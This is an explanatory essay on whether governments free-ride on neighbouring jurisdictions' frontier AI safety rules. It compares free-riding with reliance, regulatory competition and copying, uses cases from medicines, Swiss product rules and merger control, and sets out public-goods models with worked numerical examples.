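# Regulatory free-riding between neighbouring jurisdictions on frontier AI safety

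## Why one government's AI rules matter to its neighbours

Regulatory free-riding on AI safety happens when a government does less than it otherwise would because it expects another jurisdiction's rules to protect its people, while it contributes nothing to the cost of those rules. The suspicion that governments do this starts from the fact that a few companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI models, and people use the same models almost everywhere. A rule that one large jurisdiction imposes on those companies can therefore change the models people use in countries without such a rule.

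### A few models, used everywhere

The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write text, generate images, program and operate a computer, unlike systems that do a single job, such as playing chess or ranking search results. Which models count as frontier changes quickly. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute found that two models anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier.

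A leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment guided by nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

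Few organisations can pay that. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey, counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba account for 42 releases in a year with 95 notable models. "Notable" is a looser category than "frontier", since researchers at the institute Epoch AI pick the models by hand for technical advances, citations or historical significance. Stanford HAI describes the frontier itself as increasingly concentrated.

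Leading AI systems have users nearly everywhere. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use them each week. In some countries that is over half the population, though across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below a tenth. Distribution is easy because, in the most common arrangement, the company keeps the model on servers it controls and customers send requests over the internet. Businesses in healthcare, finance and education build their own products on the same few models, so a single fault can appear in many sectors and countries at once.

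Bengio and colleagues trace the cross-border problem to companies developing a system in one jurisdiction and deploying it in others, where the harm may fall on a country that had no part in building it. Without strong international coordination, governments find it harder to deal with such harms, or with firms that relocate to escape strict rules. Some states also have much less capacity to govern AI than others, and incompatible national standards can split markets or weaken safety measures. But coordination also limits sovereignty, leaves less room to try out different rules, and can require long negotiations between governments that want different things.

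Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, had already drawn a sharper conclusion. Since AI products cross borders, and so do the effects of accidents and misuse, national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the nation that adopts it. If so, every government has a stake in what other governments require of developers. (It may also conclude that its own rules would achieve little, which is a different thought from hoping that a neighbour will pay.)

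### Two things a government can pay for

A government that wants safer frontier models can spend money and political effort on binding rules for the companies that develop them. EU rules, for instance, require a company to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models.

Or the government can build evaluation capacity, meaning the staff, computing power, tools and model access it needs to test frontier models itself. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a recent example. The institute, a research body inside a British ministry, tested whether OpenAI's models could find and exploit a way into a practice copy of a company network without human help. The network's designers had not deliberately planted one, but both models named in the title succeeded. The models' cyber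 safeguards were switched off, so the result shows what the models can do but gives little evidence of what an ordinary customer could get from them. A government can run that kind of test only if it has skilled people and a developer willing to cooperate.

Without evaluation capacity, a regulator depends heavily on what companies report about their own models. A testing body without legal powers may discover a danger but be unable to make anyone fix it. Rules and testing also help people abroad in different ways. A rule protects them if the company changes what it offers abroad, whereas test results can help any government that reads them. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) introduces a public summary of two years of such testing, which is free to read, including in countries that have never tested a model.

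### Exhaust fumes and cleaner engines

Car exhaust illustrates the main economic ideas behind the free-riding argument. A driver pays for the petrol, but people on the pavement breathe the fumes. Economists call a harm like this, which falls on people outside the transaction, an externality. Clean air is a public good because one person can enjoy it without reducing what is left for others, and nobody can easily exclude a particular resident from it.

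Suppose a large country requires cleaner engines, and carmakers fit them to every car they sell to avoid running two production lines. The air also improves in the small country next door, although its parliament has passed no such rule, and its car buyers may pay more. Both effects are regulatory spillovers, the protections or costs that one jurisdiction's rules bring to people in another.

Like the fumes, AI can harm people who neither make nor use the product. When someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim bears the harm. Bengio and colleagues give this as a typical market failure, because the cost of developing the product doesn't reflect all the harm it does to society. Developers then have too little incentive to spend on prevention, which is the usual reason for a government to step in.

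A government that writes strict AI rules or runs good safety tests bears the cost at home, while some of the benefit goes to foreigners who pay it no taxes. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that nations, like companies, may underinvest in safety when they can benefit from others' spending. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, similarly says that countries gain when others restrict dangerous capabilities but would rather keep their own advantages in development. These are claims about incentives, not evidence that any particular government has acted on them.

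AI safety also fits the definition of a public good less neatly than clean air does. A low risk of catastrophe fits it well, because a country can hardly enjoy it alone. The inputs do not, because, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, one user can take computing power, research money and specialised staff from another. The knowledge these inputs produce is easy to share, unless a government keeps it secret for the sake of a technological lead. A company can also sometimes confine a rule's benefit to one territory. For example, it might include a warning notice in the French version of an app but not in the Swiss version. A government can therefore free-ride only on the parts of a neighbour's effort whose benefits cross the border.

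### Which jurisdictions count as neighbours

"Neighbouring" here means close enough in trade, law or geography that one market's rules plausibly shape what the other receives. A shared border helps but is not necessary. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, an article on the EU as a setter of global standards, explains the trade route through what scholars call non-divisibility, where some firms find separating their EU supply from the rest so costly that applying the EU standard everywhere is cheaper. The best-known digital case is the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, where legal closeness also mattered because other countries wanted to meet its standards so that data could keep flowing. Whether two jurisdictions count as neighbours can therefore depend on the product. The influence is also usually unequal, since a market of several hundred million people shapes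 what a small one receives far more than the reverse.

The EU AI Act is the AI regime that observers most often expect to bind global firms. *Risk without borders*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, calls it one of the first binding AI regulations in the world. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions apply in stages, as the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) sets out. Companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models have had to meet their duties since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties, including through fines, on 2 August 2026. It is unclear how much of the resulting protection reaches people outside the EU, and much of the free-riding argument depends on the answer.

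### The argument in five premises

The argument that a government is free-riding on its neighbour, to the detriment of safety overall, has five premises:

1. The neighbour's rules bind the global firms.
2. The resulting safety reaches the government's own people.
3. The government expects this.
4. It therefore does less than it otherwise would.
5. The total, across all the jurisdictions concerned, is too low.

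Researchers can test the first four separately because each depends on different evidence. For the first, they can use legal texts and enforcement to establish which duties a company has and what happens if it ignores them. For the second, they need to compare what the company does inside and outside the regulated market, for each model and safeguard. The third is about what ministers and officials believed, so researchers can look in their consultations, strategies and speeches.

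A neighbour's AI rules may protect a country whose government never counted on them. That government is lucky, and it would be unfair to call it a free-rider. It is worse when a government counts on protection that never arrives, because its people then have neither their own rules nor the neighbour's to protect them.

The fourth premise is the hardest to establish, because "therefore" is a claim about what the government would have done if its neighbour had not acted. A lack of AI safety laws is weak evidence of free-riding, since governments with other motives could look the same from outside. Bengio and colleagues observe that countries may hold back on safety measures when they think others are not adopting comparable ones. This differs from free-riding, in which a government does little because its neighbour does a lot. A small market might also keep its rules light to preserve its access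 to powerful AI, since Ho and colleagues mention that developers may be unwilling to export it to countries whose rules are inconsistent or unsuitable.

The fifth premise does not follow automatically from the other four. The usual benchmark for "too low" is the amount of safety that governments would choose together if they counted the benefits to everyone. When one government does less, the total falls short of that amount only if its contribution would have added something and nobody else makes up the difference. If twenty institutes ran the same test on the same model, they would add some confidence in the result, but far less than twenty times the safety. Blomquist and colleagues borrow the term "privileged group" from the economist Mancur Olson for actors with enough resources and self-interest to supply a public good whatever others do. A great power that enforces safety standards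 for its own reasons might be such an actor, and the rest of the world would benefit without contributing. They also warn that great powers acting alone may feed a race between them, which would reduce the safety they supply. The neighbour's rules might also be badly designed, in which case a second government that copied them would add burdens but little safety.

So a government could satisfy the first four premises without making the world less safe. Even without free-riding, the total could be far too low if every government underestimates the risk.

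## What counts as free-riding and what only looks like it

A government free-rides on a neighbour's rules when those rules benefit its own people, it expects that benefit, and it makes less effort itself as a result, while paying nothing towards the cost of the rules.

### The three conditions

Suppose a large federation requires AI companies to test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon, and to fix any that could. The companies sell the same version of each model everywhere, so the small republic next door gets the fixed models too. The republic's ministers were about to pass a similar law and hire 40 people to enforce it. They realise that the federation's law will protect their voters anyway, so they drop the bill, and they send the federation no money or staff. This is regulatory free-riding, and its size is roughly the 40 enforcement jobs the republic decided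 not to fill.

If the companies repair only the version they sell inside the federation, the republic doesn't get the repaired models, and its ministers have miscalculated. If the republic's bill failed because its government fell, before anyone in the ministries had read the federation's law, the repaired models are a windfall, because the republic never decided to rely on that law.

The republic might also never have meant to legislate, whatever the federation did. Its ministers know it benefits from the federation's law, but it would have no more inspectors without that law. Or the ministers might drop their bill and lend the federation ten of the testers they would have hired. They would then be sharing the work, though their share would be small.

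Many people would still call the republic a free-rider, even though it never meant to legislate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes someone who reasons that he or she is better off keeping the money whether or not others provide a good. In ordinary speech, that person free-rides if the others contribute. The entry adds that if nobody contributes, there is a free-rider problem but no free-riding. The definition here is narrower because the dispute is about whether one jurisdiction's law causes another to do less. A government that would have done nothing anyway is not evidence of that, though it may deserve criticism for other reasons.

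Free-riding is also a matter of degree. If the republic hires 15 inspectors instead of 40, it has free-ridden by 25 inspectors. It is better to apply the word to a particular task than to a whole government, since a country can leave rule-writing to its neighbour and still pay for a lot of testing.

### Six look-alikes

Regulatory reliance, the practice closest to free-riding, is the open use of another regulator's decisions in place of one's own, under set conditions. Regulators of medicines and medical devices have done the most to formalise it. The *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), from the international device regulators' forum IMDRF, uses the World Health Organization's definition, under which the relying authority gives significant weight to someone else's assessment but remains accountable for the decision.

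The MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure*, guidance from Britain's medicines regulator, sets out how this works for drugs. Since January 2024, a company with an approval from a listed regulator can submit that regulator's assessment reports in Britain. The list covers Australia, Canada, Switzerland, Singapore, Japan, the United States, and the EU with its partners in the European Economic Area. The MHRA then makes a targeted assessment in 60 days, or 110 for harder cases, compared with 210 on the national timetable. It can still refuse the drug. Applicants pay more than £68,000 for the work, according to Citeline's *UK's New International Recognition Procedure A 'Win-Win' For Stakeholders*.

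The guidance limits free-riding by requiring that the foreign approval be based on a full, standalone review, so a company cannot use an approval that itself relied on another regulator's. Without that condition, a series of regulators could each rely on another's approval without any of them reading the trial data.

Swissmedic, the Swiss medicines agency, has a similar route. It uses the results of foreign assessments in its own review, turns down requests that fail its criteria, and cuts some fees by 60 per cent when the foreign work provides a suitable basis. Swissmedic is also on the MHRA's list, so each agency can save work by using the other's reviews.

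Whether relying on another regulator's work counts as free-riding also depends on what an authority does with the savings. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) recommends that regulators spend more on work nobody abroad can do for them, such as market surveillance and oversight of local manufacturers. An authority that instead cuts its budget by the amount it saves, and never produces a review that others can use, is moving towards free-riding.

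In regulatory competition, unlike free-riding, a government keeps its rules light to attract or retain firms, investment or products. Corporate tax is the standard example. Ireland set its rate on trading profits at 12.5 per cent in 2003 and used it for two decades to draw in multinationals, not because ministers hoped that higher taxes in Germany would protect anyone in Ireland.

This kind of competition depends on how cheaply firms can move. *Regulatory Competition and Anticorruption Law* (2012) contrasts places where a firm can change its legal home at little expense with countries that apply the law of its "real seat", which it can change only by moving its actual operations. The article also calls regulatory competition presumptively desirable where there are no externalities, but that defence is weak for frontier AI because much of the possible harm falls on people outside the jurisdiction.

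A government may also hold back to learn from a first mover. Australia required plain cigarette packets from December 2012. In July 2013, British ministers said they would wait to see the Australian results before deciding, and Britain's own requirement took effect in May 2016. Britain was not free-riding, because Australia's packets did not protect British smokers. Britain stood to gain only information. Opponents suspected the ministers of giving in to tobacco companies, and waiting for evidence can be an excuse, but a government that is really waiting for evidence stops waiting when it arrives.

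Some governments would like to regulate a foreign firm but can't make it obey. *Extraterritorial Merger Control Enforcement in Small Economies* (Paas-Mohando, 2014) describes Israel's response when Unilever bought the American ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. Israel's competition authority thought the purchase would harm competition in the country's ice-cream market. But if it had prohibited the deal, the companies might well have gone ahead and stopped selling in Israel. So the authority settled for requiring that an independent distributor set its own prices and that the supply be at least as good and as plentiful as before. Paas-Mohando considers such remedies weak, but the authority had no better option.

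Then there is honest disagreement, where a government thinks the neighbour's rule is not worth having, at least at home. Gal (2013), in *Merger Policy for Small and Micro Jurisdictions*, gives a respectable reason for it in competition law. Firms in a small economy may need to merge to reach an efficient size, so a strict rule that suits a large economy could do damage there. (Gal adds that a bad merger can also do more harm in a small market, because few rivals remain to discipline the merged firm. The argument is for different rules rather than for none.)

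*How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, argues that EU-style digital rules raise costs and slow the adoption of technology in poorer countries, and make it harder for local firms to compete with Western ones. A minister who believes this has a reason to regulate less, whatever the EU does.

Copying a neighbour's text is the easiest of the six to tell apart from free-riding, although the copier does get something for nothing. Greenland and the Faroe Islands followed Danish competition law. Gal explains that a ready-made law is attractive because it saves a government the work of deciding what it should contain, and because it comes with a history of interpretation that keeps growing in its home country. When the text comes from the EU, scholars call this the de jure Brussels effect. The copying government saves on drafting,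 but it still has to staff an authority, hear cases and put up with complaints from the firms it regulates.

### EU-approved goods in Swiss shops

Switzerland has done something that looks much more like free-riding. Since 1 July 2010, as MLL News' *Swiss Unilateral Introduction of the "Cassis de Dijon" Principle* explains, products in legal circulation in the EU or the EEA may in principle go on sale in Switzerland without additional controls, even if they don't comply with Swiss regulations. The name comes from a European court case about a blackcurrant liqueur. Switzerland adopted the principle alone, by changing its own law. (It is separate from the Swiss-EU agreement on conformity assessment.)

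SME Portal's *How the Cassis de Dijon principle works*, a Swiss government guide, lists exceptions to the policy, including products subject to approval, such as medicines, and products that need an import permit. *Cassis de Dijon principle*, from Switzerland's State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO), adds that food needs authorisation before its first sale, and that the authorisation then covers all food of the same type. Swiss authorities may still inspect anything on the market.

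Even so, all three conditions seem to hold. Swiss shoppers benefit from EU product rules, and the government expects them to, as it wrote into a statute. The government also does less itself. It gave up many pre-sale checks, and SECO credits the principle with impeding new Swiss rules that would have diverged from the EU's. The principle doesn't commit Switzerland to help pay for writing EU rules or enforcing them in EU factories.

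One reason to call it a fair division of labour is that Switzerland mostly gave up a second check on goods that already met a comparable standard. SECO's 2013 review found no negative effect on the overall level of protection, though SECO was judging its own policy. The motive also had little to do with saving on safety. Swissinfo's *Prices for EU goods could drop in July* (2010) linked the change to high Swiss prices, which it blamed on weak competition and strict import rules.

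EU manufacturers benefited too, because they gained a new market without a second round of paperwork. The trade publication Just Food noted that the Swiss asked for no matching concession from the EU in their decree on food. The Swiss have kept their own standards where they disagree with the EU's, as with their strict ban on genetically modified food.

Switzerland does a little worse on fairness than on harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual moral objection to free-riding is that the free-rider claims a privilege that works only because others don't claim it too. Not every country could accept other countries' product rules and stop writing its own. The philosopher Robert Nozick defended free-riders by comparing unrequested public benefits to books that a gang throws into your house before demanding payment. His defence doesn't apply to Switzerland, which chose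 this benefit. Still, it would be unreasonable to expect a country of nine million people to write half of Europe's product rules. The arrangement is probably a fair division of labour on checking, with a small free ride on the work of writing the rules, which the EU would have done anyway.

The one real drawback is that when a second authority stops checking, everyone loses a chance to catch the first authority's mistakes. A Swiss inspector who found a fault in a toaster, for example, could have warned buyers in Lyon as well as in Bern.

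### Global mergers and small competition authorities

Competition authorities review large mergers and can prohibit them, or attach conditions, if they would leave customers with too little choice. A merger between two multinationals may affect dozens of countries, and most of the small ones leave the hard decisions to larger authorities. According to an article by Gal, quoted on the blog Derecho de la Competencia (2009), authorities in small or developing countries often review international mergers but seldom try to prohibit them.

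The same reason constrained Israel in the ice cream case. Suppose a company earns €10 million a year in a small country and expects a merger to bring in an extra €50 million a year elsewhere. If the small country forbids the merger, the company can leave, losing the €10 million but gaining the €50 million. Shoppers there would then have no supplier, which may well be worse for them than a merged one. Both sides can work this out, so nobody believes the country's threat to block the merger. Gal calls such countries "effect-takers".

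Countries that don't review a merger often get protection anyway. *The International Antitrust Paradox* (2026) studies large cross-border mergers and finds that a few pivotal jurisdictions have disproportionate influence over their outcomes. A global deal needs clearance from every major regulator, so the strictest one in effect decides for everybody. If it blocks a deal, customers in countries that never reviewed the deal also keep their choice of suppliers.

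So the small country benefits, and its officials presumably know it, but it usually doesn't meet the third condition, which is doing less because others do more. If the EU and the United States stopped reviewing mergers, Israel's authority would still lack the power to stop Unilever, so calling it a free-rider would get the cause wrong.

The protection is also not very dependable. Paas-Mohando calls reliance on larger authorities a partial solution, since they look at effects in their own markets and may approve a merger that creates a national champion. Some practitioners reply that small states underestimate their own power, because big companies hate being caught breaking rules and notify small authorities as reliably as large ones. In Paas-Mohando's experience, this is generally true of notification, but she expects less compliance when a merger is truly contentious. Small EU members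 have a better option because they can refer some mergers to the European Commission, which has the fines and legal reach to enforce its decisions. The members share the work with the Commission on written terms and help pay for it.

Britain is an awkward comparison because it can't claim to be too weak to act. In 2023 its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) blocked Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, and the companies restructured the deal to win its approval. Since then the CMA has adopted a "wait and see" policy. The law firm Mills & Reeve describes guidance of October 2025 under which the CMA holds back when remedies agreed elsewhere would probably deal with British concerns. Britain's benefit from other regulators' work, its expectation of that benefit and its own reduced effort are therefore all documented.

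The motive is less clear. The law firm Cooley (2026) attributes the CMA's retreat from global deals to a wish not to be seen as blocking investment, which is regulatory competition. That motive can work together with free-riding, since courting investors puts domestic consumers at less risk when a foreign authority is protecting them. The CMA has also made little use of its formal wait-and-see policy so far. The Global Legal Post counts two cases in 2025-26, one that another jurisdiction had cleared and one still pending in late April 2026.

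According to the economic consultancy Compass Lexecon (2026), the CMA made eight significant merger interventions in 2025, the fewest in 20 years, and a shortage of mergers doesn't explain the drop. Two formal cases can't explain much of it either. Britain's policy on global mergers therefore looks like a mixture of reliance, regulatory competition and some free-riding. How much of it is free-riding depends on what the CMA would do if foreign regulators stopped securing remedies.

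### Five tests

Nobody can know a cabinet's motives directly, but the rival explanations predict different behaviour that outsiders can observe. In the table, "effort" means a government's own rules, enforcement and testing on the risk in question.

| Explanation | Reasons officials state | Timing relative to the neighbour's law | If the neighbour weakens its rules | Where effort is lowest | Payment or help in kind |
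|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Anything respectable, such as innovation or flexibility | Plans shrink once the law looks likely | Effort rises | Where the expected spillover is largest | None |
| Regulatory reliance | A named foreign regulator and the conditions for trusting it | Checks shrink after a formal decision to rely | The government's own checks return | Where a trusted regulator has done the same check | Reviews others can use, local monitoring |
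| Regulatory competition | Growth and investment | Rules loosen when there are firms to win or keep | Effort stays low or falls further | Where firms can move most easily | None to the neighbour, perhaps subsidies to firms |
| Waiting to learn | Lack of evidence, ideally with a review date | A delay, then a decision when results arrive | Depends on what the weakening reveals about the rule | Where the rule's effects are least certain | Perhaps research on the results |
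| Lack of power | Foreign firms would ignore the rule or leave | Little effort before or after | Little change | Where the local market matters least to the firms | Help in kind where possible |
| Honest disagreement | The rule's costs and flaws | Objections do not depend on the law's arrival | No change | Where officials think the rule does least good | None, or money for another approach |
| Copying | Consistency with the neighbour | A similar law follows | The copy stays as it is or follows the original down | In drafting, not in enforcement | Pays for its own enforcement |

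Stated reasons are the easiest evidence to collect but also the weakest, because no government likes to tell its voters or its neighbour that it is leaving the burden to someone else. David Hume saw this problem in the 1730s. In a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that when a thousand people must drain a meadow together, each "seeks a pretext to free himself of the trouble and expense".

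A pretext works only if it sounds like an honest reason. If nine in ten free-riding governments cite innovation, and so do nine in ten governments that sincerely worry about it, then citing innovation is no evidence of which kind a government is. If a minister says that the country needs no law because the EU's will cover it, that is good evidence that the government at least expects this, because the remark is embarrassing. If no minister says so, that is very weak evidence either way.

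The timing of a government's decisions is better evidence. If a government had no plans before its neighbour acted and has none afterwards, lack of power or honest disagreement explains its inaction at least as well as free-riding does. But a change of plans after the neighbour acts may not be free-riding either. A competitor may loosen its rules to attract firms that dislike the new law, and a cautious government may wait to see the law's results. Governments can also anticipate a neighbour's law and change their plans before it takes effect. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than three years before it entered into force, so another government could have scaled back its plans at any point in between.

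The best way to identify free-riding is to see how a government responds when its neighbour weakens its rules. A free-rider and a regulatory competitor both benefit from a strict neighbour, the free-rider because the rules protect it and the competitor because firms might leave the neighbour. Both may do less while the neighbour is tightening its rules, so an observer can't easily tell them apart. If the neighbour loosens its rules, the free-rider loses protection and has a reason to replace it. The competitor loses its advantage and, if anything, has a reason to cut its own rules further. Governments that lack the power to regulate or dislike the rule have no new reason to act.

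This is also the closest anyone can get to observing the third condition directly, because some of the neighbour's protection actually disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a theoretical parallel, in which someone may have an incentive not to pay for a police force that millions of others support, but may join a local patrol if there are no police. The example shows that such a switch can be rational, but it isn't evidence that governments make it.

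The test can't separate free-riding from regulatory reliance, because the same rise in effort is expected under both. Telling them apart takes other evidence, mainly openness and payment. The test also works only if the weakened rule protected people across the border. If the EU dropped a divisible duty, meaning one that a company can fulfil for a single territory, such as a notice to users, people outside would lose nothing and a free-rider would have no reason to do more. A common cause can hide the effect, since the lobbying that persuades one government to weaken its rules may also work on the next. And because a government can't hire a team of model testers in a month, the rise in effort is likely to appear first in budgets and draft bills.

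There is some theory on whether effort is lowest where the expected spillover is largest. Matschke (2021), in *International Financial Regulation*, models banking rules and finds that countries with smaller banking sectors have an incentive to free-ride on foreign regulation, because they take less of the damage from fragile banks into account. Low effort in small countries would fit that model, but it would fit a lack of power just as well, since small countries are the easiest for firms to ignore.

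With enough data, researchers can try to separate such effects. When one country allows high drug prices, it helps pay for research that benefits patients everywhere, which tempts other countries to keep their own prices low. Pertile, Gamba and Forster modelled this in *Free-Riding in Pharmaceutical Price Regulation* and tested the model on 70 cancer drugs in 25 rich countries. There are far fewer frontier AI laws to compare, so it is more practical to compare duties within one country, where the ministers and the size of the market stay the same. If its government neglects risks that a neighbour's rules reduce for everyone, but acts on similar risks where the neighbour's protection stops at the border, free-riding becomes a more likely explanation.

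The most direct test is whether a government pays towards its neighbour's rules, because paying nothing is part of the definition of free-riding. Help in kind, such as staff, computing power or test results, counts as payment only if it lowers the cost or raises the quality of the neighbour's work. Giving the neighbour's regulator test results it can use therefore counts, but spending the same money on subsidies for domestic AI companies does not.

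## The economics of leaving safety to a neighbour

Economists have had a theory since the 1950s of how much people will pay for something that others enjoy too. Applied to neighbouring governments, it implies that very little may be wasted when a small country relies on a large one, but a good deal can be wasted when two countries of equal size rely on each other. People who accuse governments of free-riding tend to miss this difference.

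### Why nobody pays for the last unit

Paul Samuelson set out the modern theory of public goods in a two-and-a-half-page article in 1954, and later traced its ideas to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years. Critics attacked the article on various grounds, as *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"* (2009) recounts, but it prompted a large body of research.

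In the theory of public goods, another unit is worth buying whenever its value to everyone combined exceeds its cost, because everyone benefits from the same unit. Someone buying a sandwich, by contrast, only compares its price with its value to them. If a safety test costs 10 and the results are worth 4 to each of five countries, the results are worth 20 in total and the countries should run the test, but none of them would pay for it alone. They could split the bill according to how much each says the results are worth, but Samuelson pointed out that each would then have a selfish reason to understate that value.

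In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) asked why the United States spent a larger share of its income on defence than its European NATO allies, who were much nearer the front line. Their example has two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which pay the same price for a unit of defence. Big Atlantis values defence more, so it buys more. Its purchase also protects Little Atlantis, which then has more defence than it would have bought alone and so buys nothing.

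That extreme version ignores how a country's willingness to pay changes as it gives up other things. Olson and Zeckhauser show that the split stays uneven even without this simplification. Suppose two countries have the same income per person, but one has twice the population and spends exactly twice as much on defence. Both benefit from the same total. One more unit is worth twice as much to the larger country but costs each of them the same. So either the larger country wants to buy more or the smaller one wants to buy less, and the split does not stay proportional.

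Bargaining doesn't help the large country much. If it threatens to stop contributing, the small one has little reason to believe it, because the large country would lose the most by carrying out the threat. It would also have little to gain, since a small ally can only ever add a small contribution. (The EU is in a similar position. It could hardly punish Switzerland by asking companies to make their models less safe there.)

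Olson and Zeckhauser also suggested that neutral or pacifist ideas may appeal to small countries partly because even large sacrifices by these countries barely change the global balance. If so, a country's position can shape what its people sincerely believe, which makes it harder to tell free-riders from honest sceptics. A minister may sincerely believe that AI rules are pointless partly because the country has never had to depend on its own rules.

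Twenty years later, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) put the theory in general form in *On the private provision of public goods*. They proved that under very weak assumptions there is exactly one Nash equilibrium, a pattern of contributions in which nobody would gain by changing only their own, and that a small redistribution of wealth among the contributors does not change the total. If a rich government gives a poorer one €10 million for AI testing, and both already pay for tests whose results anyone can use, the poorer one spends €10 million more on testing and the rich one €10 million less. A larger gift can change the total by changing who contributes.

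Real contributors probably don't behave so neatly. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that if people gave to charity only for the public good, the fraction who give would shrink towards zero as the economy grew. The fraction hasn't shrunk that way, so people must have other motives for giving, and so do governments. A testing institute gives ministers expert advice and a working relationship with the companies, which a government may want even if another country's institute is better.

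### Two governments and a formula

Numbers make the incentives easier to see. Imagine two governments that each decide how much to spend on frontier AI safety. Each chooses its spending to make the following as large as possible:

v × ln(protection) − spending

Here v is how much the government values protection, which depends mainly on how many people and how much property it has to protect. The natural logarithm, ln, builds in diminishing returns, so that going from 10 units of protection to 20 is worth as much as going from 20 to 40. Some protection comes from the neighbour:

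protection = own spending + s × neighbour's spending

The share s is the size of the regulatory spillover. It ranges from 0, where the neighbour's spending brings no benefit across the border, to 1, where that spending is as good as one's own. For the AI Act, s surely varies from duty to duty.

One more unit of protection is worth v divided by the protection the government already has, and it costs 1. The government therefore stops when its protection equals v. Whatever arrives free from next door counts towards that target, so:

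own spending = v − s × neighbour's spending

or zero, if the result is negative.

If a large regulator (v = 100) gets no benefit from the efforts of a small neighbour (v = 20), it spends 100 whatever the neighbour does. The small country spends 20 if the spillover, s, is 0, 10 if s is 0.1, and nothing once s reaches 0.2. Its people have 20 units of protection in all three cases, so up to that point the spillover makes the country richer but no safer. Its protection rises only when s exceeds 0.2, and at s = 0.5 it has 50 units while spending nothing.

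This is free-riding by the definition, but it does surprisingly little harm, measured against the spending that would maximise the two countries' combined welfare. With s at 0.1, the large regulator would then spend 111.1 instead of 100, and the small country 8.9 instead of 10, so the free-rider would do even less. The loss arises because nobody pays the large regulator for the benefit its spending brings the small country. It therefore stops at 100, although one more unit would still be worth 1.1 to the two countries together.

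Even this waste is small. The joint plan yields about 0.5 units more in total than the governments achieve by acting separately. Under the plan the small country would gain 1.1 units and the large one would lose 0.6, so both would be better off if the small country paid the large one an amount between 0.6 and 1.1.

The same formula shows why free-riding is hard to detect even when a neighbour weakens its rules. The free-rider raises its own spending only enough to replace the protection it has lost. If the large regulator halves its spending from 100 to 50, the small country (with s still at 0.1) raises its spending from 10 to 15. An observer has to distinguish that five-unit increase from all the other changes that affect a budget.

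If the neighbours are equals, with v at 100 for each and s at 0.5 in both directions, each spends 66.7 and gets 33.3 units of protection from the other, which brings it to its target of 100. If each spent 100 instead, each would have 150 units of protection and would be about 7 units better off after paying for them. Mutual free-riding is much more wasteful than the one-sided kind because, at 66.7, another unit of spending is worth 1.5 to the pair but only 1 to the government that pays for it.

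If both governments promised to spend 100, each would have an incentive to break the promise. When one keeps it, the other does best by spending only 50, which leaves it 9 units better off than if both had spent 100. The government that kept the promise ends up 11 units worse off than if neither had promised anything.

A government can also gain by moving first. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian shows that when contributors to a simple total choose in turn rather than simultaneously, the total is the same or lower, because the first may be able to leave the work to the other. If one of the two equal governments could commit first, it would spend only 33.3. Its neighbour would respond with 83.3, and their combined spending would fall from 133.3 to 116.7. An early, very public promise of light regulation might therefore be a way to leave safety work to a neighbour.

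So far both governments have known s, but in reality ministers have to guess it and can guess wrong. If the small country believes s is 0.2 when it is really 0.05, it spends nothing and gets 5 units of protection. Had it known the true figure, it would have spent 15 and had 20 units. The mistake lowers its welfare by 12.7 units, more than 20 times what the two countries together lost by not having a joint plan in the one-sided case. The large regulator spends 100 either way and loses nothing.

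The opposite mistake does less harm. If s is really 0.2 but the government believes it is 0.05, it spends 15 unnecessarily and ends up with 35 units of protection, for a net loss of 3.8. The ratio between the two losses depends on the logarithmic curve, which makes protection extremely valuable when there is very little of it, and would be different with another curve. But for a risk where having almost no protection is much worse than having too much, a government that is unsure of s should spend more than its best guess implies.

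### When efforts do not simply add up

The formula treats spending at home and abroad as interchangeable, apart from the discount s. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that public goods often don't work that way. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets the smallest amount that anyone contributes, and with a best-shot good, the largest. Varian illustrates the differences with a city's defences. If a wall's strength depends on all the builders' labour, their efforts add up. If attackers climb over at the lowest point, only the height of that stretch matters. If the city has several walls, perhaps only the highest one matters.

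In the table, v is still 100 for the large country and 20 for the small one, and both receive the full benefit of any protection that results.

| How efforts combine | Large country spends | Small country spends | Best joint plan | Joint gain from that plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 | 0 | 120 in total | 1.9 |
| Best shot | 100 | 0 | 120 by one country | 1.9 |
| Weakest link | 20 | 20 | 60 each | 51.8 |

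For the weakest-link good, the large country matches its neighbour's spending of 20, because spending more would gain it nothing. (They could also get stuck lower, for instance at 10 each, if neither expects the other to spend more.) The small country's low spending does serious damage, and the large country would willingly pay it to do more. Yet the small country isn't free-riding, because it spends exactly what it would have spent alone and gets no more than it pays for.

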